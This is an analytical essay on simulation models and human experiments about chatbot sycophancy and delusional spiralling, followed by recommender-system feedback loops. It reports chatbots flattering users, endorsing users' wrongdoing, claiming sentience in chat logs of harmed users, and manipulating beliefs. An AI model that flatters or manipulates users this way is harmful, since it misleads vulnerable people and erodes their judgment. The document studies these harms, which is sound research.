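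Read literally, the model of delusional spiralling is like Axelrod's simulation in that it gives a counterexample to the claim that some condition is necessary. Here the claim is that only faulty reasoners spiral. In a looser version, people with ordinary reasoning spiral mainly because they misplace their trust in flattering replies. For all anyone knows, that version could be true, and it is the one a regulator would want investigated.

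### Rubin's case for using simple models

Hannah Rubin, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, argues in a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* discussion with Šešelja that highly idealised models can inform policy in at least two ways. Researchers can use them to refute a general claim on which a policy rests, and to show how a policy could backfire.

She thinks a model has refuted the claim that more communication leads to better beliefs. The claim sounds obviously true, and it could justify policies that make scientists share more of their results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two theories much as gamblers choose between two slot machines. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (Frey and Šešelja, 2018) gives the settings. The better theory succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%. Each round,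 every scientist tests their preferred theory 1,000 times, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

When two theories are this close, a scientist who tests each one 1,000 times will see the worse one come out ahead about 47% of the time. If all the scientists see each other's results, an early run of bad luck can turn the whole community against the better theory, and once they stop testing it, they don't discover the mistake. If they are arranged in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, misleading results spread slowly, and some scientists are likely to be still working on the better theory when it starts to look good again. The ring settled on the better theory most often and the fully connected community least often. Rubin thinks this is a reason to be wary of increasing the flow of information indiscriminately, but not a guide to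 how to organise science.

Rubin's own work includes an example of a policy that could backfire. Some reformers want to abolish peer review before publication, so that researchers post their papers online and review happens afterwards. In Rubin's model, the attention a paper gets depends partly on its author's social position, which in turn depends partly on the attention her earlier papers got. A researcher on the margins gets few readers, so she gains little prestige, and her next paper gets even fewer readers. The reform would make social position matter more than it does now, so it would probably widen existing gaps, including those by gender and race.

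Two other philosophers had already thought of this danger and judged it highly speculative. Rubin says her model makes it less speculative by showing the loop occur. She also argues that a trial wouldn't have revealed it, because if only a few journals tried the new system, researchers on the margins could still publish in the others and the loop would never start.

Some harms appear only when nearly everyone is affected, which I think is an important argument for simulation in general. The lock-in that Qiu and colleagues simulated, in which a whole population and its AI adviser converge on a shared error, may be one of these harms. An experiment on a few hundred separate users could easily miss it.

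Rubin also cites a model by Dai and colleagues of what happens when only some firms follow a fair-hiring rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group makes up half of all applicants but gets 20% of the jobs. If every firm hired in proportion to the overall pool, the group's share would rise to 50%. If half the firms did so and nothing else changed, it would rise to 35%, half of the possible gain. But members of the group have a reason to apply to the fair firms, which still give them only half of their jobs however many apply. The other firms then get fewer applicants from the group and might give it 10% of their jobs instead of 20%. The group's total share would then be 30%, a third of the possible gain. Similarly, a regulator who persuades only some developers to make their chatbots less flattering should consider whether the users who most enjoy flattery will switch to other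 chatbots.

Rubin responds to the objection that anyone could have thought of these problems without a model. She argues that a person committed to the opposite view will want to know exactly how the problem arises, and that explaining this in enough detail amounts to building a model. In her view, a model can count without matching data if its simulated people appear to behave as real people do, which modellers call face validation. But she agrees that policy shouldn't rest on highly simplified models alone.

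### Šešelja's reply

In her commentary on Rubin's essay, Dunja Šešelja asks how to tell which models deserve to be taken seriously. Her first example is a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied team of problem-solvers beats a team of the best individuals. People have summarised the result as "diversity trumps ability" and used it to support diversity policies in many settings. When later researchers gave the model a more realistic notion of expertise, the result no longer reliably held. Because the result depends on an odd representation of experts, it isn't a good reason to have diverse teams, though there may be excellent other reasons.

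Thomas Schelling's model of segregation places two kinds of household on a checkerboard, and each household moves if too few of its neighbours are like itself. Even if no household is hostile to the other kind and each is content to be in a local minority, the moves can produce a sharply divided board, because a household that leaves makes its old neighbourhood slightly less attractive to others of its kind. The pattern keeps appearing when researchers change the numbers and the form of the preferences, so it doesn't depend on one exact set of assumptions about them.

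But Schelling's model leaves out institutional racism and every other cause of segregation except households' preferences. Two cities could have identical maps even if families in one sorted themselves as Schelling describes, while banks in the other refused mortgages to black families outside certain districts. The model reproduces both maps. A campaign to make residents more tolerant might help the first city, but it wouldn't change what the banks do in the second. As Šešelja says, omitting the familiar causes makes the result surprising, but it also makes the model unfit to guide policy where those causes operate.

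A fragile model may misrepresent its subject, and even a robust model may represent something that didn't cause the harm in a particular case. For example, two users of a flattering chatbot may have similar transcripts but have deteriorated for different reasons, one because the chatbot flattered her and the other because he was already becoming ill.

### What robustness leaves out

In robustness analysis, researchers either vary the numbers in a model, which is called sensitivity analysis, or replace its simplifying assumptions. Researchers have tested Zollman's result both ways. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner varied the numbers and found that the ring has an advantage only in a small part of the range, where the theories are nearly equal, the community is small and each round produces little data. Frey and Šešelja changed the assumptions by letting scientists stick with a theory for a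 while after the evidence had begun to favour its rival, or treat two theories as equally good when the difference was small. Either change alone removed the ring's advantage.

A model can pass such tests and still be wrong, because every version of it may share an unrealistic assumption that nobody thought to change. Konigsberg's reconstruction of the spiral model suggests that the arithmetic is right, but his naive users, like those in the original, trust every reply. If real people usually stop trusting a chatbot after a dozen suspiciously agreeable answers, both simulations will be wrong in the same way.

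Empirical embedding uses measurements to decide which assumptions to test. The measurements can inform a model's numbers, as when researchers use publication records to set the structure of a simulated scientific community. They can also inform its rules, as when researchers base simulated drivers on how real drivers respond to congestion. For delusional spiralling, the most useful number would be how often a chatbot picks the most flattering thing to say. The benchmark that Chandra and colleagues cite measures something else, so that part of their model isn't empirically embedded yet.

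Embedding a model in a real case can change the answer, as Frey and Šešelja found when they applied theirs to a case that had interested Zollman. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether bacteria or excess acid caused stomach ulcers. They dropped the bacterial theory in the 1950s after a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and returned to it only 30 years later, when Warren and Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*. Antibiotics now succeed in around 90% of cases and antacids in fewer than 30%, a much larger gap than between Zollman's 50% and 49.9%. Frey and Šešelja therefore made the better theory grow more successful over time. They kept only the runs in which both theories had supporters at the start, as both did historically, and excluded the variant in which scientists never united behind the wrong theory.

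In the remaining runs, the ring again did better in that its scientists spent less time agreeing on the wrong theory. But making scientists more cautious about abandoning a theory could help more than changing who talked to whom. Anyone who had acted on the original result alone would have restricted communication and perhaps missed the more useful remedy.

Output validation checks a model's results rather than what goes into it. Šešelja's example is a model by Justin Bruner in which members of a minority become disadvantaged merely because their group is smaller. Mohseni and colleagues later ran an experiment with people and found evidence of the same effect.

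A match between a simulation and a real case is weaker evidence when the modellers already knew about the case. Chandra and colleagues had read about Torres before they built their model, and a model designed to produce spirals can be expected to produce them. A prediction that could easily have failed would be better evidence. The model makes some odd predictions, such as that among users who start out 90% confident of the truth, a chatbot that flatters half the time will delude more people than one that flatters constantly. If an experiment found that, the match would be hard to explain by hindsight.

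Šešelja concedes that a model which has passed only a basic plausibility check can still supply hypotheses for policy debate and motivate further research. Requiring more than this of every model before anyone may mention it to a policymaker would, she writes, be "hopelessly demanding". Her remaining disagreement with Rubin is over whether a merely plausible model can count against a policy, as Rubin thinks, or can only raise a question for policymakers to consider. I think this depends on what the policy assumes. A plausible exception counts against a policy that assumes something can never happen, but does little to weaken one that assumes it is unlikely.

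### Does calling it "how-possibly" help?

Frey and Šešelja are harsher in their joint paper. After critics showed that Zollman's result was fragile, some suggested reading it as a how-possibly explanation. Frey and Šešelja reply that this doesn't rescue it. They borrow Paul Pfleiderer's parody of a model that includes the pleasant buzz of alcohol but leaves out liver disease, drink-driving, lost jobs and every other drawback. It follows from the model's assumptions that people should drink during all their waking hours. This result also shows a possibility in some sense, but nobody learns anything about drinking from it.

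They object that the model doesn't help answer relevant questions about what would happen if something were different. A model can easily fail in this way when it departs from reality in many ways at once, because nobody can tell which departure produced the result. They don't object to the scenario being unreal, since unreal scenarios can be informative.

It is worth showing that a harm can happen when somebody has denied that it can. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien say that a model of something unreal fails if it contradicts no claim that people seriously hold. The drinking model fails because no one claims that constant drinking would be a bad idea even if alcohol had no drawbacks. But people do claim that more communication always improves science, and that only irrational people fall for a chatbot's flattery. In *The computational philosophy*, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) compare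 simulations to thought experiments, which philosophers have long used for such purposes. Šešelja (2022) reports their view that a model meant only to illustrate a possibility may not need validation, and that plausibility arguments and simplified historical cases can justify it instead.

This answer works against the parody, but it assumes that a toy model can show what is objectively possible, which isn't obvious. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* asks what would justify using a model this way when no confirmed theory supports it. Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, suggests that a model can serve as a counterpart to the real system if it is similar in the relevant ways. I know that my mug can break because I've seen similar mugs break. By the same reasoning, if a simulated user resembles people in whatever produces a spiral,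 then a simulated spiral shows that a person could spiral too. Whether the simulated user does resemble people in this way is an empirical question, so a defender of unvalidated models needs at least some of the evidence that Šešelja asks for.

Chandra and colleagues' model does better on Frey and Šešelja's test than the parody. Its comparison of flattery with random invention shows how much of the delusion in the model is due to flattery. That finding may not carry over to real chatbots, but it is definite enough to check. Šešelja has since taken a milder view in *Perspectives on Science*. She still regards highly idealised models of science as mainly exploratory, but values them for what they reveal about scientific rationality in theory.

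### An inference, not an observation

The philosophers Claus Beisbart and John Norton argue that a simulation is an inference from assumptions, not an observation. This is easy to forget because the output looks like data. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting, enough to estimate the model's rate of delusion to within about one percentage point. A million conversations would narrow that to a tenth of a point, but only by showing more precisely what follows from the model's rules. Even an imprecise study of 50 real users would add information about people that more simulated conversations could not.

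A programming error can also make a simulation produce results that don't follow from its assumptions. Šešelja mentions that other researchers found such an error in a well-known simulation of how scientists divide their labour. Modellers distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what its designer intended, from validation, which checks that the design fits the world. A published simulation needs verification even if its only purpose is to show that something is logically possible.

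The reply to Beisbart and Norton is that people learn a great deal from inferences, because they don't see all the consequences of what they already accept. Šešelja says that an adequate simulation should produce results that aren't obvious from its assumptions, since otherwise there would be no point in running it. For example, Chandra and colleagues found in their simulation that, once a user has been warned, a flatterer who tells only the truth can be more dangerous than one who lies. Few people would have guessed this just from knowing that a flatterer chooses his words to please.

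I think both sides are right. A simulation shows what would follow if users and chatbots behaved in a certain way. That finding may be new and important, but it gives no reason to believe that they do behave that way.

### Can a truthful chatbot mislead?

One round of conversation is enough to show that a truthful chatbot can mislead, which would refute a developer who told a regulator otherwise. Suppose an undecided user says she is worried about vaccines, and her chatbot finds two headlines, one reassuring and one alarming. If she saw both, they would cancel out. The chatbot shows her only the alarming one, which is true. She assumes it was picked at random, and her confidence that vaccines are dangerous rises to 60%.

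This example requires only a true statement, an omission, and a user who doesn't know about the omission. The user needn't be a perfect reasoner, because anyone who moves towards the alarming headline at all has been misled. This is the kind of possibility a regulator needs to have established, and establishing it doesn't require a computer. The simulation also shows that such nudges can accumulate until the user is nearly certain.

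The simulation of the factual sycophant is also a counterexample to a more careful claim the developer could make, that truthfulness removes whatever risk flattery adds. The factual sycophant deluded more simulated users than the impartial chatbot did. The developer could make this weaker claim because even an impartial chatbot will occasionally mislead a user through bad luck, so "cannot mislead" may not have been meant literally.

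Rubin gives a parallel example from a model by Holman and Bruner. Companies fund researchers whose methods are legitimate but happen to favour industry. Those researchers publish more and train more students, so their methods spread and the field comes to favour industry, although no individual has been corrupted. Rules about personal honesty don't prevent this, just as rules against false statements don't prevent a chatbot from choosing convenient truths.

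A simulated case of a truthful chatbot misleading a user is a counterexample to the claim that truthful chatbots never mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. The counterexample would be equally valid if they misled one user in ten or one in ten million. It is also compatible with the claims that truthful chatbots rarely mislead and that they mislead less than untruthful ones. The simulation found the latter for users who trust every reply.

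The difference matters when a regulator drafts a rule. A rule that exempts every truthful chatbot from further checks assumes that truthfulness is sufficient, and the counterexample shows that it isn't. Requiring truthfulness as one safeguard among several doesn't assume this. It could still backfire in the way Rubin has in mind, if developers stopped chatbots from inventing facts but not from flattering users, and users who had learned to spot convenient inventions didn't notice when a chatbot gave them only the true facts that suited them. Nobody knows whether this would happen outside the model. A regulator who had read about it would at least know to check which facts a chatbot leaves out, as well as whether the ones it gives are true.

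## What happened when the sycophancy models were tested on people?

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University built a model of sycophancy, then ran an experiment to see whether people behave as it predicts. Their paper, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, came out in February 2026, the same month as the model by Chandra and colleagues. In both models, the user goes wrong because she treats replies chosen to suit her as independent evidence. Researchers have tested parts of this mechanism on about 7,000 people, mostly the parts that operate within a single conversation.

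### Why the average user learns nothing

Batista and Griffiths' user states one of her hypotheses, picking each with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and the chatbot generates an example to match. The vaccine headlines show what this does to her confidence. Suppose she is 60% confident that vaccines are safe. Six times in ten she says so, and the chatbot gives her a headline that is reassuring with probability 3/5. Four times in ten she says the opposite, and the probability is 2/5. Overall, she sees a reassuring headline 52% of the time. It raises her confidence to about 69%, while an alarming one lowers it to 50%. Her average confidence afterwards is

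$$0.52 \times 0.692 + 0.48 \times 0.50 = 0.60$$

which is where she started. The general version works for any number of hypotheses. If $d_0$ is the evidence she began with, $d_1$ the chatbot's example, $h$ any hypothesis and $h^*$ the one she stated, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0,d_1)\big] = \int \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \, \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)\, \mathrm{d}d_1 = p(h \mid d_0)$$

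The bottom of the fraction is how likely she thinks the example is. The sum to the right of the fraction is how likely the chatbot is to produce it. These are the same number, so they cancel. The truth about vaccines doesn't appear in the formula, so she gets no closer to it.

Her own confidence still changes with every example, and over a long conversation it settles close to certainty in one hypothesis or another. Her chance of becoming certain of a hypothesis equals her initial confidence in it. Of 100 users who start 60% confident that vaccines are safe, about 60 become certain they are safe and about 40 become certain they are dangerous. The average is still 60%, so a survey that tracked only average opinion would show no effect.

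### A guessing game with GPT-5.1

For the experiment, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Someone who suspects the rule is "increases by two" tends to try triples that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12, and so never discovers that the real rule is broader. In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples.

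Each of the 557 participants saw 2-4-6, stated a guess, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot then showed a new triple and the participant guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot behaved. (The percentages give the share of participants whose final guess was correct.)

- It showed triples from a prepared list of random even numbers: 29.5%.
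- It showed triples that broke the participant's guess but obeyed the true rule: 14.1%.
- It praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about which triples to choose: 11.8%.
- It showed triples that fitted both the guess and the true rule: 8.4%.
- It ran the game with its default behaviour: 5.9%.

People who played with the default chatbot therefore found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random triples. Their confidence also rose by 5.4 points, while confidence fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random triples. This supports two parts of the mechanism. A chatbot seems to pick examples that fit the user's guess even when nobody has told it to flatter, and people treat those examples as support for the guess.

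Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figures. Batista and Griffiths's planned comparison between the chatbot that confirmed guesses and the one that broke them found no statistically significant difference in discovery (8.4% against 14.1%, $p = .143$). If the two chatbots had the same effect, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in seven. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the one that broke guesses ($p = .043$), but only on a test for a difference in the predicted direction. The comparison with random triples was exploratory, but the difference it found was much too large to be luck. It also best matches the derivation, because random triples are an unbiased sample of what the rule allows.

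People also dropped out at different rates. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. If the people who left had given up on the puzzle, the results overstate how much random triples helped. But even if all of them had failed, the group's discovery rate would fall only from 29.5% to about 25%.

A more serious limitation is how little confidence rose. Nearly all of the 62-point gap between the default chatbot and the random triples comes from the random triples lowering people's confidence. The experiment mainly found that an agreeable chatbot keeps people from discovering a mistake, which is a real harm but falls short of a spiral. Participants also saw only two triples from the chatbot before their last rating, and even in Chandra and colleagues' model a spiral takes at least 12 replies.

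It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was flattering users. Batista and Griffiths point out that it may have simply misunderstood them, treating a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. The effect on the user is the same either way, but the two problems might need different remedies.

The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the task, earned $1.10, and had no reason to care about the answer. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs because people hold them more firmly, or stronger because developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

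### Arguments with friends and family

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, chose a subject that people do care about. They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Eleven language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but these models clearly flattered users in ordinary conversations too.

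In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or opposed them. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The other two experiments used imaginary disputes and found effects roughly one and a half to three times as large, which is a reason not to rely on imaginary disputes alone. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

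In these experiments, agreeable replies seemed to change people's minds about their own lives. The results also support the assumption that users misplace their trust, as the simulated naive user does. People who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by its flattery, and many described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

The main weakness is that the comparison chatbot was critical rather than neutral. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from people backing down after criticism. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that participants tended to read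 neutral replies as approval.

Which of the two caused the difference matters to developers. If flattery makes people self-righteous, removing it solves the problem. But if people only reconsider when told they are wrong, developers would have to build a chatbot that criticises its users, which would be much harder to sell. Participants who were flattered were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

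### Three weeks of flattery

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (May 2026). They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The suggested topics were questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

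The table compares the flattering chatbot with the neutral one, using data from 1,364 people. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At $d = 0.2$, a randomly chosen person from the higher group scores above a randomly chosen person from the lower group about 56% of the time.

| Outcome | Effect of flattery ($d$) | Statistically significant? |
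|---|---|---|
| Turning to the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

The significant effects are small and concern relationships rather than beliefs. The result most relevant to delusional spiralling is that people with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation didn't make participants blame the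 other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did.

That is evidence against the simple claim that flattery makes everyone steadily surer of themselves. But Batista and Griffiths report other experiments, by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference, since a flattering chatbot looks worse when compared with one that argues.

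The three-week trial is a poor test of a spiral, though. The chatbot's memory reset after every conversation and participants chose from 16 topics, so confidence in a single belief had little chance to build across sessions the way it did for Eugene Torres. The trial tested whether repeated flattery changes people in general, not whether a chatbot that remembers past conversations can deepen one belief over weeks.

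The study was also too small to detect rare harms. About 350 people had the flattering chatbot, if the four groups were equal. If one such user in 10,000 spiraled into delusion within three weeks, the chance of seeing even one case in that group would be about 3%. If the researchers had looked for delusions and found none, they could only have ruled out rates above roughly 1%, and harm to 1% of chatbot users would be a catastrophe.

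### The chat logs of 19 people

Researchers can't ethically put people through a full delusional spiral in an experiment, but they can study people who have already been through one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers developed 28 categories by reading the logs, then used a language model to label every message.

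More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. One participant began using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters, and another participant died by suicide.

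The logs include the long exchanges in which a belief grows, which the experiments leave out. In the logs, the chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and added that it had enormous implications, so the belief became more extravagant. The simulations lack this change because they use two fixed statements. A model that included it might produce spirals more easily or in different people.

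But we can't tell from these logs how common spirals are. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 users were bound to show such signs. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many people used the same chatbots and came to no harm.

Without a comparison group, we also can't identify a cause. Suppose that chatbots are sycophantic in 70% of their messages to harmed users and, to invent a figure, in 70% of their messages to everyone else. We couldn't then infer from a sycophantic message which kind of user had received it, so its Bayes factor would be 1. If the figure for everyone else were 35%, the Bayes factor would be 2, which would at least link sycophancy with harm. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary users also get plenty of flattery.

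The most suggestive pattern in the logs has the same problem. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a chatbot may both talk longer and declare their love. Moore and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Mehta and colleagues' statistical analysis of chat logs accounts better for the order of events, but it can't rule out an unobserved cause either.

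The labels also contain errors. The language model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time in a sample of messages. Of the 133 messages it flagged as containing violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed only 82 when they read them.

Researchers could run a better study without exposing anyone to flattery. They could collect equally long logs from heavy users who came to no harm, match them to the harmed users by age and psychiatric history, and compare the two groups. This wouldn't establish whether sycophancy caused the harm, but it would show whether the harmed users had received more of it, or a different kind.

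### How common are the spirals?

Most of the numbers are counts of reported cases. When Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. These counts show that the problem is real, but they depend on who comes forward and what doctors write down.

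OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania is probably the most useful figure for judging a mass-market product, because it covers users in general. It is nearly 1,900 times the number of cases the Human Line Project had documented. But nobody knows how many of those users show signs because of the chatbot. A share of 1% would be 5,600 people, and 10% would be 56,000. The study of Vanderbilt's medical records tried to identify cases in which a chatbot was responsible, but only among psychiatric patients, so its rate doesn't apply to chatbot users as a whole.

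Developers could narrow the range. OpenAI could compare the rate of these signs before and after it makes a model less sycophantic, if it measured them the same way both times. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. They also urge caution about any proportion based on a language model's labels, after seeing how often their own labelling tool was wrong.

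### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory can also weaken belief in it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported a lasting reduction, and Cheng and colleagues cite it as evidence of how persuasive AI can be. This is the most important evidence against the idea that discussing a false belief with a chatbot is dangerous in itself.

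This result is consistent with the models of sycophancy. A chatbot that argues someone out of a conspiracy theory isn't flattering them, and in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, an honest chatbot leads most users to the truth. But the result is evidence against a common reading of those models, that people who believe strange things will only listen to a chatbot that agrees with them. It also shows a drawback of some remedies. A developer that stopped its chatbot from discussing conspiracy theories would prevent some spirals, but would also prevent the chatbot from correcting false beliefs.

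Long emotional conversations aren't necessarily harmful either. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list. The trial's results may not carry over to a general-purpose chatbot.

Chatbots can evidently move beliefs in either direction. Whether they do more good or harm in ordinary use depends on how often they correct people and how often they agree with them. Most of these experiments can't measure that, because the researchers decided in advance which the chatbot would do. Batista and Griffiths' default condition is an exception, and in it the chatbot mostly left people with their mistakes. That experiment used a single number puzzle, which isn't enough to generalise from. More experiments with unmodified chatbots and real beliefs would be valuable, and probably safe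 if the beliefs were mild.

### Do warnings work?

In the simulations, warning users prevents most spirals but not all. A label is the simplest way to warn real users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label and found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. The researchers would call a label ineffective only if they could be confident that any benefit was smaller than $d = 0.15$.

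Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected them just as much. Lower trust should have protected them if they had updated their beliefs the way the simulated users did.

A more specific warning worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). The researchers had people talk to a chatbot that was trying to manipulate them towards a negative belief, and gave some of them an interface that exposed the chatbot's tactics. Participants moved 15.3 points towards the belief without the interface and 3.3 points with it. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in whatever they ended up believing.

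The interface resembles the warning in the simulation more closely than a label does, because the simulated user learns exactly how the chatbot picks its replies. The comparison is imperfect, since a flatterer agrees with what people already believe instead of pushing them towards something new, as a manipulator does. People may resent manipulation but enjoy flattery, even after somebody has pointed it out. The same kind of interface would be easy to test on a sycophantic chatbot.

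The model of delusional spiralling makes four predictions that matter for policy, and the table sets them against the experiments on people.

| Prediction | Have these experiments tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More sycophancy gives more spirals | Only for milder effects than a spiral | Cheng and colleagues found that flattery left people surer they were right than criticism did. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant increase in certainty over a neutral chatbot. |
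| Truthful chatbots still mislead | Yes, in a number puzzle | Batista and Griffiths showed people triples that fitted both their guess and the true rule. Those who failed to find the rule still became 10.5 points more confident. |
| Warnings help only partly | Yes, for influence but not for spirals | Labels did not reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence. The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* removed most of a manipulative chatbot's influence. |
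| Extreme flattery is easier to detect | Not directly, because they did not compare mild flattery with extreme flattery | Ibrahim and colleagues' participants could tell the flattering chatbot from the others. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called a flattering chatbot objective. |

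## How have other simulated harms of algorithms fared against data?

The models of sycophancy date from 2026, so there is still little evidence on them. Researchers have had longer to check some older simulations of harm by algorithms. In four of these, as in the delusional spiral, a system's output returns to it as input. They concern video recommendations, AI models trained on AI-generated text, pricing software, and AI advice to a whole population.

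### Recommendations that narrow what people watch

A recommender system, such as the one that suggests videos on YouTube, learns from what its users click. But users click partly on whatever it puts at the top of the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated where this leads. Each of 100 users picks one item at every step, while ten new items arrive. She picks the one with the highest value of

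$$n^{-0.8} \times P$$

where $P$ is how much she expects to enjoy the item and $n$ is its place in the list. To be chosen over the item in first place, an item in tenth place has to look 6.3 times as appealing. The system makes no allowance for this. It treats each click as a sign of taste, then retrains on clicks that its own list helped to produce.

The simulated users consumed increasingly similar things without enjoying them more. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a tool for rerunning such models, the loop made users more alike than recommendations that perfectly matched their tastes would have. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held when they used other formulas for the effect of an item's place in the list.

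In this model, users' tastes never change, so it can't show anyone becoming polarised, only people watching the same things. The public worry was about opinions. In a "filter bubble", the system keeps offering people more of what they already agree with, and in a "rabbit hole", what it offers also gets more extreme. To simulate either effect on opinions, a modeller must add a rule for how watching or reading changes a person. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulated long-term use of a recommender with 40,000 annotated news articles and found growing political polarisation, which a correction to the recommendations slowed but didn't stop. Any such result depends on the rule for how people change, which is hard to check without studying real people.

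Audits of the real YouTube gave conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another, covering 800 political channels, that found the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral content. Many audits use "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate viewers. These test the real recommender, but their clicks follow a script, so they have the same weakness as the simulated users in chatbot tests.

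The best test so far, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used human participants. The team, which included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the 2017 simulation, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four preregistered experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later watched up to five videos, choosing each next video from four recommendations. For one group, most of the four shared the slant of the video just watched, while for the other, two shared it and two opposed it. The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by assigning people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

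The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. This result is fairly consistent with the 2017 simulation, which concerned behaviour, but is evidence against the claim that YouTube was radicalising its users en masse.

The experiments could have missed smaller or slower harms. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, whereas the loop in the simulations runs for many rounds of retraining. The experiments would also have missed rare effects, as would the three-week trial of flattery. An effect on one viewer in 1,000 would reach fewer than ten of the participants, but about two million of YouTube's 2.1 billion monthly users. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable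 groups.

The simulations of polarisation may also have tracked the wrong thing. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain compared the earlier experiments with a newer one, run on the social network X during the 2024 US election. The researcher concluded that changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see measurably affects how they feel about the other side. A model that tracked only the slant of posts would leave out the effect of hostility.

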